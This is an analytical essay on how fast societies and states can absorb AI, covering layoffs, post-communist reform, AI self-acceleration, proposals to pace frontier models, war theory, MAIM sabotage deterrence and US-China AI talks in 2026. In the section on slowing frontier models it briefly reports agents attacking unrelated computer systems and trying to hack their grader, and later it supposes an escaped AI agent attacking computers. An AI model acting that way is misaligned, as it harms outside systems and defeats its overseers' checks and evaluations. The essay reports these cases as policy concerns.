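The best direct evidence comes from American layoffs. In *Recessions and the Costs of Job Loss* (2011), Steven Davis and Till von Wachter followed men who had lost steady jobs in mass layoffs. Those laid off when the national unemployment rate was below 6 percent lost earnings worth 1.4 years of their old pay, compared with 2.8 years when it was above 8 percent. This roughly fits the squared cost. But some of the extra loss occurs because recessions reduce demand for workers, whereas AI could displace people while the economy is growing.

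Ponticelli and Voth found a similar pattern with budget cuts, where large cuts increased unrest but mild ones made no difference. Budget cuts are only an analogy for layoffs.

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) think it plausible that transition costs rise with the speed of technological change. They give no estimate, and their only example is the "China shock", when a surge of Chinese imports damaged American manufacturing towns. Daron Acemoglu and colleagues estimated in 2016 that this competition eliminated up to 2.4 million American jobs between 1999 and 2011. That is about 0.15 percent of workers a year, for which the squared formula gives a cost of only 0.002 percent of GDP. The real harm was far greater because the losses were concentrated in particular towns. A government should therefore worry more about how quickly jobs disappear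 in one place or occupation than about the national pace of displacement.

### Fast and gradual reform after communism

When communist governments fell between 1989 and 1991, more than two dozen countries had to move millions of people out of state industries. Some tried "shock therapy", freeing prices, opening trade and cutting subsidies almost at once, while others moved gradually. The figures below are approximate and come from official statistics, which exaggerate the losses because they counted goods made under communism that nobody had wanted and missed much of the new private economy.

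| Country | Pace of reform | Fall in output from 1989 to the lowest point | Political result in the 1990s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland | Fast | 20% | Reformers lost the 1993 election, and democracy held |
| Hungary | Gradual | 20% | Peaceful changes of government |
| Russia | Fast start, then partial | 45% | Armed conflict between president and parliament in 1993 |
| Ukraine | Late | 60% | Peaceful change of president in 1994 |
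| Uzbekistan | Slow | 20% | Dictatorship throughout |

Poland freed most prices in January 1990, and unemployment rose from almost nothing to 16 percent by the end of 1993. Grzegorz Ekiert and Jan Kubik counted roughly 300 protests a year, mostly strikes and demonstrations. Voters replaced the reformers with a coalition led by former communists, which kept most of the reforms. Poland had much social unrest in these years but little turbulence, because people could oppose the government without breaking the political system.

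Russia freed most prices in January 1992, but its central bank kept lending to failing firms, and prices rose about 26-fold that year. In October 1993 President Boris Yeltsin ordered tanks to fire on the parliament building, after a struggle over economic policy and the constitution. The official death toll was nearly 150.

The table does not support a simple rule about speed. Poland and Hungary chose different speeds and had similar falls in output, while Ukraine waited and did worst. The countries also started in very different positions. Most Polish farmland was already private, and the first reform government had the trust of Solidarity, a mass trade union. Ukraine and Russia had lived under central planning for much longer and depended on trade within the Soviet Union, and that trade collapsed. Uzbekistan could sell its cotton abroad and had its own energy.

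The direction of causation is also unclear, because a government with capable officials and public support can reform faster. Vladimir Popov argued in *Shock Therapy versus Gradualism* (2000) that starting conditions and the strength of institutions explained the depth of the recessions better than the speed of reform. A 2016 Cato Institute study by Oleh Havrylyshyn and two co-authors found that fast reformers ended up richer and freer, but it could not fully separate the effect of speed from the effects of capable officials and public support.

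Gradual reform had its own political danger. In *Winners Take All* (1998), Joel Hellman found that the main opponents of further reform were often the people who had gained most from the early stages, such as managers who bought goods at controlled prices and sold them at market prices. In a slow AI transition, companies that profit from the early stages could likewise have time to block later rules that would spread the gains.

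The closest match to the model is East Germany, where roughly a third of jobs disappeared within about three years of German monetary union in July 1990. Western Germany sent transfers worth about 4 percent of its GDP a year, and more than a million easterners moved west. Democratic government survived despite serious violence. In August 1992, rioters in Rostock attacked the homes of asylum seekers and Vietnamese workers for several days while neighbors applauded. This suggests that a political system can survive very fast displacement if a rich neighbor pays and offers other jobs. If AI displaced workers everywhere at once, no such neighbor would exist. But AI would also raise output, whereas output in East Germany fell.

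### Whether AI is speeding up its own progress

All of this assumes that a government can choose a pace. Choosing one would be harder if AI systems began to improve AI faster and faster without extra staff or computing power, a process Cunningham and colleagues call self-sustaining acceleration.

They measure capabilities with an index made by the research group Epoch AI. Each extra point on the index helps researchers to find better algorithms, and better algorithms raise the next model's score. Acceleration sustains itself when the product of three quantities is greater than 1:

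- Return to research. Algorithms have improved about threefold a year while research effort has also grown about threefold, so this is roughly 1.
- Effect of algorithms on capabilities. Epoch's data suggest a value of about 6.5.
- Effect of capabilities on research. Nobody has measured this well, but it would have to exceed 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15.

One more index point would therefore have to make AI research at least 15 percent more productive. A rough check is to compare two Anthropic models 16 points apart. Anthropic's engineers said that AI had made them about four times as productive by the time of the later model. The sixteenth root of 4 is about 1.09, so each point raised productivity by about 9 percent, below the 15 percent threshold. The engineers would have had to become about nine times as productive to reach it.

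The authors think the fourfold figure is probably too high, which makes the result more reassuring. But 9 percent is an average over more than a year, and they believe the return has been rising. Shortages of chips or data could still slow progress.

Newer evidence is more worrying. METR, an evaluation group whose staff worked inside Anthropic, published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR mainly concludes that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI is probably responsible for most of the speedup. The plausible range is about 1.3 to 3 times. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) adds that the estimate falls to 1.4 times when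 METR includes models from all developers.

A doubling does not prove that the acceleration would continue without more chips and staff. Outsiders also can't check the conclusion properly, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

Faster AI research would not necessarily displace workers faster. Cunningham and colleagues think capabilities may first accelerate in tasks with answers that are easy to check, such as mathematics and programming, while messier work changes slowly. The transition could then take two years for programmers and twenty for nurses.

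### Slowing the most capable models

Developers decide how quickly new models arrive, and employers decide how quickly to use them, so a government could slow either without slowing the other. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues for slowing the developers, including Anthropic, which he runs. He argues that AI is already speeding up its own development and could advance faster than people's ability to control it. He also cites a recent incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack the system grading them. Nobody was hurt, but Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could be capable of taking over the entire internet.

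Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models of that time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous behavior. They can learn a lot from today's models, and he believes an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk of disaster. He wants companies to continue training but take enough time to make each model safe, and he wants outside evaluators to confirm that they have.

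In the model above, postponing the whole transition by a year costs 0.2 years of GDP, because the country gets the full 20 percent gain for one year less. This is twice the cost of stretching the transition by a year, and it doesn't reduce the number of people who lose their jobs each year once the transition starts. Postponement is therefore worthwhile only if people use the time to make AI safer or to prepare laws and benefits. Amodei's plan would cost less than a full postponement, since people could keep adopting existing models.

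In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees that a commercial race is dangerous but objects to letting the companies regulate themselves. Anthropic was ahead of its rivals and preparing to go public when Amodei published his plan, and the leading company has an obvious interest in rules that keep every company in its current position. This is a good reason for someone else to set the pace, but it doesn't show that the present pace is safe.

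### Slowing adoption, or paying for its effects

A government worried mainly about jobs could slow the replacement of workers without restricting AI research. During his 2019 presidential campaign, Bill de Blasio, then mayor of New York, proposed a federal commission that could grant or refuse companies permission to automate. A tax on robots or AI systems would be a milder measure.

Some economic research supports slowing automation. *Inefficient Automation*, by Martin Beraja and Nathan Zorzi, shows that companies can automate too quickly even on efficiency grounds, because they don't fully account for the harm to displaced workers who can't borrow. *Should Robots Be Taxed?* (2022), by Joao Guerreiro, Sergio Rebelo and Pedro Teles, supports a temporary tax on robots that ends once the workers who could not retrain have retired. The best rate may be low, however. Arnaud Costinot and Iván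 Werning estimated it at between 1 and 3.7 percent for industrial robots in the United States, which would hardly change the pace of automation.

A government can slow adoption one occupation at a time and reverse the policy if it fails. But the policy is hard to enforce for office work, which companies can move abroad or quietly give to software. It also does nothing about dangerous behavior inside AI laboratories.

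In a post for the LSE Business Review, Caprettini and Voth recommend safety nets and other kinds of work instead of limits on technology. Their evidence from the Swing Riots supports the advice about other work, but their study did not test safety nets. If AI took over many occupations at once, governments following this advice would have to rely almost entirely on safety nets.

### The case for moving fast

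Some people think delay is the greater danger. The investor Marc Andreessen wrote in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) that slowing AI would cause deaths, which he called a form of murder. Amodei also takes this argument seriously. His father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later.

Bostrom, who helped to propose non-turbulence as a goal, gave the most careful version of this argument in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, since everyone alive today will die without a radical advance in medicine. About 62 million people die each year, or 0.75 percent of the world's population. If superintelligence could save nearly all of them, a year's delay would save lives on balance only if it lowered the risk of human extinction by more than 0.75 percentage points. If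 AI could prevent only a tenth of deaths, the threshold would fall to 0.075 points.

The right speed therefore depends on how much a year of safety work achieves, which nobody knows, and on whose lives count. Bostrom considers only people who already exist, and anyone who also cares about future generations should accept a much longer delay to avoid extinction. Even on his assumptions, the best strategy is often to develop advanced AI quickly and then pause briefly before using it fully. This is closer to Amodei's position than to Andreessen's.

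### Whether adoption is slow anyway

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, doubt that governments need to slow the transition. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they distinguish between inventing AI methods, developing products and adopting them, and argue that each stage has its own limits on its speed. Factories gained little from electricity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, because owners had to redesign their buildings and reorganize the work. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's economic effects to take decades too, even if the methods improve very quickly.

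They also warn against confusing access with use. By August 2024, 40 percent of American adults had used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours. Errors slow adoption further where they can do serious harm. One widely used tool for detecting sepsis did well in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals.

Their February 2026 paper, *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, supports this argument. They and several colleagues tested 14 models and found that reliability had improved much less than capability. Those models are now well out of date, and the best agents of late 2026 can often finish a day's programming work. The argument remains strong for hospitals and courts but is weaker for programming and translation, where customers can switch to AI without rebuilding anything. The fall in hiring of young people in occupations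 exposed to AI also suggests that effects can appear within a few years.

If adoption would take 20 years without intervention, the model implies that a government should speed it up, because at that pace an extra year of delay costs 0.1 years of GDP and prevents disruption worth only about 0.002 years of GDP. Narayanan and Kapoor accept regulation of specific high-risk uses but oppose drastic measures based on fear of superintelligence. They think such measures would make things worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology.

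Their argument is a good reason not to slow ordinary adoption across the economy. It is less useful against Amodei's proposal, because the agents in the incident that alarmed him did not need to be widely used to attack. On present evidence, a government has a better case for slowing the most capable models until developers can control them than for stopping a firm from using last year's model to process invoices.

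### Who could set the pace

A company can slow down alone, but its rivals may take its customers. In July 2026, senior employees of several leading AI companies signed a statement that described intense competitive pressure "not to unilaterally slow" and called for government support. Amodei therefore wants companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and on limits on unchecked progress.

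Such an agreement could be illegal. On September 18, 2026, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in a federal court in California. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reports their claim that the companies agreed to slow development and so reduced the value of paid subscriptions. The alleged agreement was made largely in public on September 12, when Amodei published his essay and the leaders of the other three companies responded with approval. The plaintiffs accept that each company may slow down on its own, and they don't object to companies asking the government for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

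The suit may well fail, since American courts usually require more evidence of an agreement than similar public statements. But a real agreement to slow down would be hard to defend on safety grounds. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding on the grounds that low prices would lead to dangerous buildings. The court held that competitors can't justify such a ban by arguing that competition itself is harmful. Amodei anticipated the problem and asked the US government to mediate talks between the companies "or at least enable" them.

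Companies or governments would also have to decide what to limit. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan 2026) describes a proposal in which each company would promise not to go below a certain loss until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomed the idea and published his company's figures, but sees three problems with relying on this measure.

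凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) summarizes the objections to a limit based on pretraining loss. Loss does not measure what a model learns in the second stage of training, reinforcement learning, when developers reward it for solving problems. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3 model but scored 137 on Anthropic's capability index, against 149 for o3, so the limit would have stopped the weaker model first. A company could also easily make its loss look worse without weakening the model. And a limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to produce models that don't do what people intend.

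Other critics are somewhat more favorable. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think the limit would help but other proposals are better. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that Anthropic also warned that companies could spend the waiting time finding better training methods. Progress might then jump when the limit ended, the kind of sudden change a slowdown is supposed to prevent.

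Kaplan would also track a finished model's overall capabilities, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Several measures are harder to cheat on than one, but a regulator would still need reliable data. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies publish how much of their research is done by AI, how well they oversee its actions, and how they divide their computing power. Amodei has also promised to give outside evaluators the same kind of access that employees have. But as the redactions in METR's assessment show, evaluators can see evidence that they aren't allowed to publish. A government regulator would need its own legal right to the data.

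A government can avoid the antitrust problem by imposing a limit itself, as the draft SAFE AI Act would allow in the United States. It could also slow development indirectly by refusing permits for data centers. Local opposition already has some of this effect. Cunningham and colleagues cite a count of at least 20 American data-center projects that developers cancelled in the first three months of 2026. Blocking data centers is a poor way to set the pace, because a town council can't judge whether a model is safe, and developers can build elsewhere. A national limit has a similar weakness, since it doesn't bind developers in other countries.

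## Preventing war and keeping agreements between states

A limit on AI that binds developers in several countries requires an agreement between states. Fast shifts in power make such agreements hard to keep and can also cause wars. By the earlier estimates, the average country's expected losses from war are greater than those from unrest.

### Why states fight wars that both would rather avoid

War destroys things that both sides want, so two states close to war should be able to find a deal that both prefer to fighting. Suppose they dispute territory worth 100, each has an even chance of winning, and each would lose 10 by fighting, whoever wins. War is then worth 40 to each side on average, so both would do better with any division that gives each more than 40. In *Rationalist explanations for war*, Fearon (1995) showed that such a deal exists under very broad conditions and asked what could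 stop rational leaders from reaching it.

Fearon gave two main explanations for war. First, states know more about their own strength and resolve than their rivals do, and they have reasons to bluff, so one side may demand too much by mistake. Second, no court or police force can make a state keep a deal once it has become powerful enough to break it, which is known as the commitment problem. Fearon also considered disputes over things that states can't divide, such as a holy city, but found this explanation less convincing.

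Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, argued that researchers had concentrated too much on bluffing and private information. These explain long wars poorly, because after several years of fighting each side knows a good deal about the other's strength. He traced three kinds of conflict to one mechanism, a large and rapid shift in power:

- preventive wars, which a state starts to stop a rival from growing stronger
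- preemptive attacks, which a state makes because whoever strikes first has an advantage
- conflicts over things that would themselves make their owner stronger, such as a strategic hill.

Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) explain that when striking first is an advantage, a state that waits gives that advantage to its opponent, which has the same effect as a sudden loss of strength. A preemptive attack can therefore be understood as a response to shifting power. They also point out that this explanation of war doesn't show how fighting solves the problem unless one side destroys the other.

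### An example with two periods

Suppose a declining state and a rising state divide a prize worth 1 in each of two periods, and both value the two prizes equally. The winner of a war in the first period would get both prizes. The declining state would win that war with probability 0.7, and fighting would reduce its gains by 0.1, so its expected value from war now is (2 × 0.7) − 0.1 = 1.3.

To keep the peace, the rising state can give up at most the whole first prize, which is worth 1. In the second period, it will offer only what the declining state could get by fighting then, which is *p* − 0.1, where *p* is the declining state's chance of winning in that period. Peace is therefore worth at most 1 + *p* − 0.1 to the declining state, which is less than 1.3 whenever *p* is below 0.4.

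| Later chance of winning | Value of war now | Most that peace can offer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.3 | 1.4 | Peace |
| 0.4 | 1.3 | 1.3 | Either |
| 0.2 | 1.3 | 1.1 | War |

The war in the last row is wasteful. If the rising state also loses 0.1 by fighting, war is worth (2 × 0.3) − 0.1 = 0.5 to it, and the two states together get 1.8 instead of 2. Both would do better if the declining state took the whole first prize and 0.4 of the second, for a total of 1.4, and the rising state took the remaining 0.6.

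This deal fails because the rising state has no reason to pay the promised 0.4 in the second period. By then the declining state has only a 0.2 chance of winning, so it will accept 0.1. The declining state can foresee this and will value the promise at only 0.1. Political Violence at a Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* points out that both states would like the guarantee to work but know it would be worthless. The rising state's leaders may be sincere, but they can't bind their successors. They can't pay in advance either, because they are already giving up everything there is to divide in the first period.

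### What would prevent the war

A slower shift in power gives the rising state time to make concessions it can deliver. If the declining state's chance of winning falls only to 0.5 by the second period, the rising state can keep the peace by giving up 0.9 of the first prize. How slow the shift must be depends on how much is at stake later. If a war now would settle eleven prizes instead of two, any fall below 0.67 would cause war. Real states often lose that much ground without fighting, so the example must leave out something important.

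This calculation leaves out that a modern war can be ruinous. If fighting cost the declining state 0.5, war now would be worth 0.9, less than the first prize alone, so the state would stay at peace however weak it expected to become. But a small increase in the cost, from 0.1 to 0.2, would leave the threshold at 0.4, because it would also weaken the state's threat to fight in the second period and so get it a worse deal then.

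The rising state could also share the source of its new power. If it gave its rival the same technology, or joint control over how both use it, the rival's later chance might stay at 0.5 or higher. Sharing works where a promise fails because it is harder to take back. Acemoglu and Robinson thought the vote was worth more to the poor than an offer of money for the same reason.

Verification helps when the declining state doesn't know whether its rival is growing stronger. Suppose a secret weapons program would cut the declining state's later chance of winning a war to 0.2, while without one the chance would stay at 0.7. Peace is worth at most 1.1 to it in the first case and 1.6 in the second, so it will fight if it thinks a program is more than 60 percent likely. Inspectors who find nothing could prevent a war over a program that doesn't exist. But if they found a program, they could make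 war more likely, unless the two states could also agree to end the program.

### Preventive wars and peaceful shifts

Several major wars fit this pattern, at least partly. In the spring of 1914 the head of the German general staff, Helmuth von Moltke, told the foreign minister that Russia would be too strong within two or three years and that Germany should fight while it could still win. Historians disagree about how much this fear influenced the decisions that July. In 1941 the United States, which supplied about four-fifths of Japan's oil, cut off sales after Japan occupied southern Indochina. Japan's leaders expected their fuel to run down while the American navy grew, and they attacked that December.

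Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro argued in *Known Unknowns* (2014) that the most dangerous shifts in power come from a decision to build new weapons, above all nuclear ones. A rival who can see the program may deter it by threatening to attack, so the risk of war is greatest when the rival can't tell whether the program exists. Their main example is the American invasion of Iraq in 2003, which the US government justified largely by weapons programs that inspectors had not found and that turned out not to exist.

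Most shifts in power do not lead to war. The American economy overtook Britain's in the late nineteenth century, and Britain responded by settling disputes with the United States and withdrawing ships from the Caribbean. The Soviet Union lost its empire between 1989 and 1991 without starting a war.

The years from 1945 to 1949 are especially hard to explain with the theory. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons, and everyone knew the Soviet Union was trying to build them. Few shifts in power have been as large or as predictable. Some American officers and intellectuals wanted a preventive war, but President Truman rejected it. The United States had few bombs at first and could not have stopped the Soviet army from overrunning Western Europe. American intelligence also thought a Soviet bomb was most likely in 1953, four years later than the actual test. And many Americans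 thought it would be wrong to start a war, a motive the two-period example leaves out.

*Destined for War* (2017), by the political scientist Graham Allison, gives the best-known count of how often war follows when a rising power threatens to displace a ruling one. It lists 16 such cases from the past 500 years, 12 of which ended in war. People often cite this figure as if it gave the odds of a war between the United States and China.

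The list of 16 rivalries, 12 of which ended in war, can't give the odds of war because it is not a random sample. Historians notice a rivalry more easily if it ended in war, and adding 16 forgotten cases that ended peacefully would cut the rate from 75 to 37.5 percent. Critics also dispute individual entries. Joseph Nye objected that Germany had already passed Britain in industrial strength by 1900, and that Germany's fear of Russia was a major cause of the war in 1914. Michael Beckley argued in *The Peril of Peaking Powers* (2023) that countries tend to become aggressive when a long period of rapid growth ends.

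Nye's and Beckley's accounts fit the commitment problem better than Allison's. In the example, a state fights because it expects to lose strength quickly, whether or not it is the leading power. In *Shifting Power, Commitment Problems, and Preventive War* (2015), Sam Bell and Jesse Johnson estimated how much power countries could expect to lose to their rivals and found that larger expected losses made war more likely. They measured power using indicators such as population, steel production and military spending, which would miss both the atomic bomb and AI.

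### Whether AI could shift power fast enough

Bostrom and colleagues thought that the first actor to control a superintelligent system might gain a decisive advantage. If AI speeds up its own development, a lead of a few months could grow. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that a lead of a year or two in superintelligence could be as decisive as the American-led coalition's technical superiority over Iraq in 1991. The essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's theory to AI and concludes that there is a significant risk of preemptive war before any state develops superintelligence.

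On this view, a government would face the same choice as the declining state in the example if it expected a rival's AI to reduce its own chance of winning a war from 0.7 to 0.2 within two years. China could be in this position if American companies kept their lead, or the United States could be if Chinese developers overtook them.

There are good reasons to doubt that AI will move the balance so far in two years. A state with nuclear missiles on submarines can still destroy its attacker's cities after losing every conventional battle. Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani argued in Foreign Affairs in 2025 that AI is unlikely to let a state find and destroy all of a rival's missiles at once, which it would have to do to be safe from retaliation. As long as that is true, war with a nuclear power remains extremely destructive, and a lead in AI can't leave that power helpless.

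Better software also has to be turned into better weapons, factories and training. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), Jeffrey Ding found that, in earlier industrial revolutions, countries rose more by spreading general technologies through their economies over decades than by inventing them first. Narayanan and Kapoor make a similar argument about AI in business. Both arguments rely on evidence from a time when machines did not help design their successors, so they are weaker if AI can do much of the engineering itself.

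In a 2025 article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, *Six ways AI could cause the next big war, and why it probably won't*, RAND researcher Zachary Burdette and three colleagues conclude that AI probably won't cause a major war. They treat a shift in the balance of power as one of several ways it could. *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, a separate RAND paper by Burdette and Hiwot Demelash, examines when a government might attack to stop a rival's progress. Much depends on what leaders believe about the stakes and about whether an attack would work.

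Those beliefs may be wrong, because AI capabilities are harder to count than tanks. A government that can't see its rival's progress can't rule out the worst. In the example, a suspicion of more than 60 percent was enough to cause a war even if the rival had built nothing. Some people still find the uncertainty reassuring, because they think leaders are unlikely to start a war over a gap they can't see. AI is unlikely to meet the theory's conditions by itself in the next year or two, and a false belief that it will is probably the greater danger.

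### Deterrence by sabotage

One proposal, *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), would use the threat of attack to keep the peace. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, wrote it with Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. The paper argues that the great powers are already in a situation it calls Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, in which rivals will sabotage any state's aggressive bid for AI dominance before it succeeds. Each state knows this, so none should make such a bid.

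The sabotage would start with spying and covert cyberattacks that spoil training runs. If these failed, a state could attack power plants or bomb data centers. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want governments to make these steps clear in advance, build data centers away from cities, and consider letting each other inspect AI projects.

In the two-period example, the declining state could use sabotage as an alternative to war. Suppose it takes the whole first prize and then tries to sabotage its rival's program. If the sabotage succeeds, the state's later chance stays at 0.7; otherwise it falls to 0.2. If sabotage works with probability *s* and the rival does not retaliate, this strategy is worth 1.1 + 0.5*s*, which is better than war when *s* is above 0.4.

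Sabotage may not be very reliable. Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, and Iraq responded with a larger, secret nuclear program. The Stuxnet computer worm, which most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, destroyed about 1,000 Iranian centrifuges in 2009 and 2010, but Iran replaced them within months. AI developers can keep copies of a model in many places, so an attack on one data center might delay them only briefly.

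Critics also doubt the comparison with nuclear deterrence. In the 2025 RAND commentary *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage*, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr warned that the proposal could make the competition less stable. Nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an attack that everyone can recognize, whereas under MAIM a state must decide to strike first, based on uncertain intelligence about a rival's research. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney argued in *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* (2025) that states would struggle to agree on what should trigger an attack, to detect that trigger in time and to make the attack effective.

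Hendrycks and Adam Khoja replied in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025) that deterrence can survive some uncertainty about where the red lines are. They have a point, since Cold War leaders never knew exactly which moves in Berlin or Cuba would start a war. Large data centers are also hard to hide, and thousands of people work on the leading models, so spies can learn a lot.

But the Cold War also shows how dangerous it is for states to discover each other's red lines by crossing them. MAIM is more convincing as a description of what governments might do in desperation than as a policy. Its inspections and clear warnings would be useful even if no state threatened to bomb a data center.

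### Agreements that can survive rapid change

Any treaty on AI will soon be out of date unless its members can change it without negotiating a new one. The 1987 Montreal Protocol on chemicals that damage the ozone layer solved this problem unusually well. Scientific panels review the evidence at least every four years, and a two-thirds majority can then tighten the limits on chemicals that the treaty already covers. The new limits bind every member without further ratification. Governments agreed in 1987 to halve production of the main chemicals, and by 1992 they had agreed that rich countries would end it by 1996. An AI treaty could use the same procedure to update its thresholds every six months. Great powers would be less willing to let a majority outvote them on a military technology, so they would probably insist on a veto.

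Verification allowed the United States and the Soviet Union to keep a treaty even though neither trusted the other. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, they destroyed 2,692 missiles, and inspectors from each side spent 13 years outside a missile plant on the other's territory. In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of violating the treaty by building a banned missile, and the treaty ended in 2019. Its end was bad for arms control, but the United States had five years to respond to the violation.

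Missiles are easier to count than AI models, which developers can copy in minutes, so inspectors would have to concentrate on the chips and electricity that large models need. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), by Mauricio Baker and colleagues, several of them at RAND, describes six fairly independent ways to check how a country uses thousands of advanced chips, including security features inside the chips, monitoring devices attached to them, and protection for whistleblowers. States could eventually rely on these methods, but engineers have not yet built or thoroughly tested many of them. The methods could also miss dangerous models that needed fewer chips, as could the FRONTIER Act's computing threshold.

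A channel for reporting incidents is much easier to set up. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, messages between Moscow and Washington took hours to arrive, and the two governments installed a direct link the next year. When Israeli forces attacked the American ship Liberty during the 1967 Arab-Israeli war, President Johnson used the link to tell Moscow that the aircraft leaving a US carrier were only going to the ship. Such a link is useful only if someone answers, and in February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defense minister refused a call from his American counterpart.

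Shared gains can give states a reason to stay in an agreement after the balance of power has changed. In 1951 France, West Germany and four neighbors agreed to put their coal and steel industries under a common authority. The arrangement helped Germany recover and gave France a say over the industries Germany would need to rearm, so France did not have to rely only on German promises. The presence of American troops in West Germany and both countries' fear of the Soviet Union also supported the arrangement. An AI agreement would lack that support.

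For AI, shared gains might mean access to the best models or a share of the profits for countries that accept inspections. Access would have to continue automatically, because if the leading state could cut it off at will, other countries would have only that state's promise to rely on. Sharing the most dangerous systems would also be risky, since another government could misuse them.

### American and Chinese talks in late 2026

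The United States and China, the two countries with the most advanced AI, have begun to use one of these tools. In May 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that they would set up a protocol on AI safety, and that such talks were possible because the United States was "in the lead", according to CNBC's *U.S. can hold AI talks with China* (2026). They held their first formal dialogue on AI in September as part of trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

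President Xi Jinping visited Washington from September 23 to 25. The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reports that Xi urged safeguards on AI while President Trump resisted limits. The official results were modest. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists a continuing dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for AI incidents. The two militaries also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible". Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, found no major breakthroughs but cited analysts who thought the regular contact between officials was worthwhile.

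*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two governments' texts on AI, which are nearly identical but use different names for the subject. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the White House said both sides had agreed to use Trump's term "super intelligence", yet the Chinese text calls it AI throughout. The difference in name matters little by itself, but it suggests how easily the two governments could disagree about what counts as an incident.

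Neither government has publicly settled that question. On November 10 Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements still did not say who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

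Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. The next day Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not act on its own in "major military actions" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (Voice of America, November 2026) reported that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement. China's account said that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control" (Catherine Thorbecke, *The AI arms race has a new front*, December 2026), but that is a general principle, not a rule for armies. Neither side has explained how the understanding would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

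A narrower but firmer agreement came in November 2024, when Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over nuclear weapons. The White House put this in writing, Reuters' *Biden, Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control nuclear weapons* (2024) reports, and the Honolulu Star-Advertiser adds that China's official summary echoed it. Two months earlier, at a summit in Seoul, China had not signed a non-binding declaration calling for the same principle, according to AFP's *China refuses to sign agreement to ban AI from controlling nuclear weapons* (2024).

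The 2026 version covers far more decisions, but "involved" is so vague that it could describe an officer who approves a hundred targets an hour. A state could also gain an advantage in battle by letting its weapons react without waiting for a person, and its rival would have no obvious way to find out beforehand. The understanding therefore has the weakness that Fearon and Powell described, unless both governments fear an accidental war more than they value the extra speed. That may well be true for nuclear weapons, but it is less certain for drones and missile defenses.

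The incident channel has better prospects because it deals mainly with misunderstanding, the other cause of war in Fearon's account. If an AI agent escaped from a Chinese company and attacked American computers, both governments would want Washington to know that Beijing had not ordered the attack. But the channel would not help against a deliberate attempt to gain a decisive lead.

### What chip controls do to the balance

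While the two governments talked, the United States also tried to stay ahead. On November 16 the Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in foreign data centers that Chinese companies rent. The rule took effect on November 19, the day Trump and Xi met. It requires licenses for advanced chips in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (November 2026). Each side can put pressure on the other. *AI’s Political Impact*, a chapter of the World Bank's World Development Report 2026, describes American controls on chips since 2018 and Chinese controls on rare earths, metals used in many electronic products.

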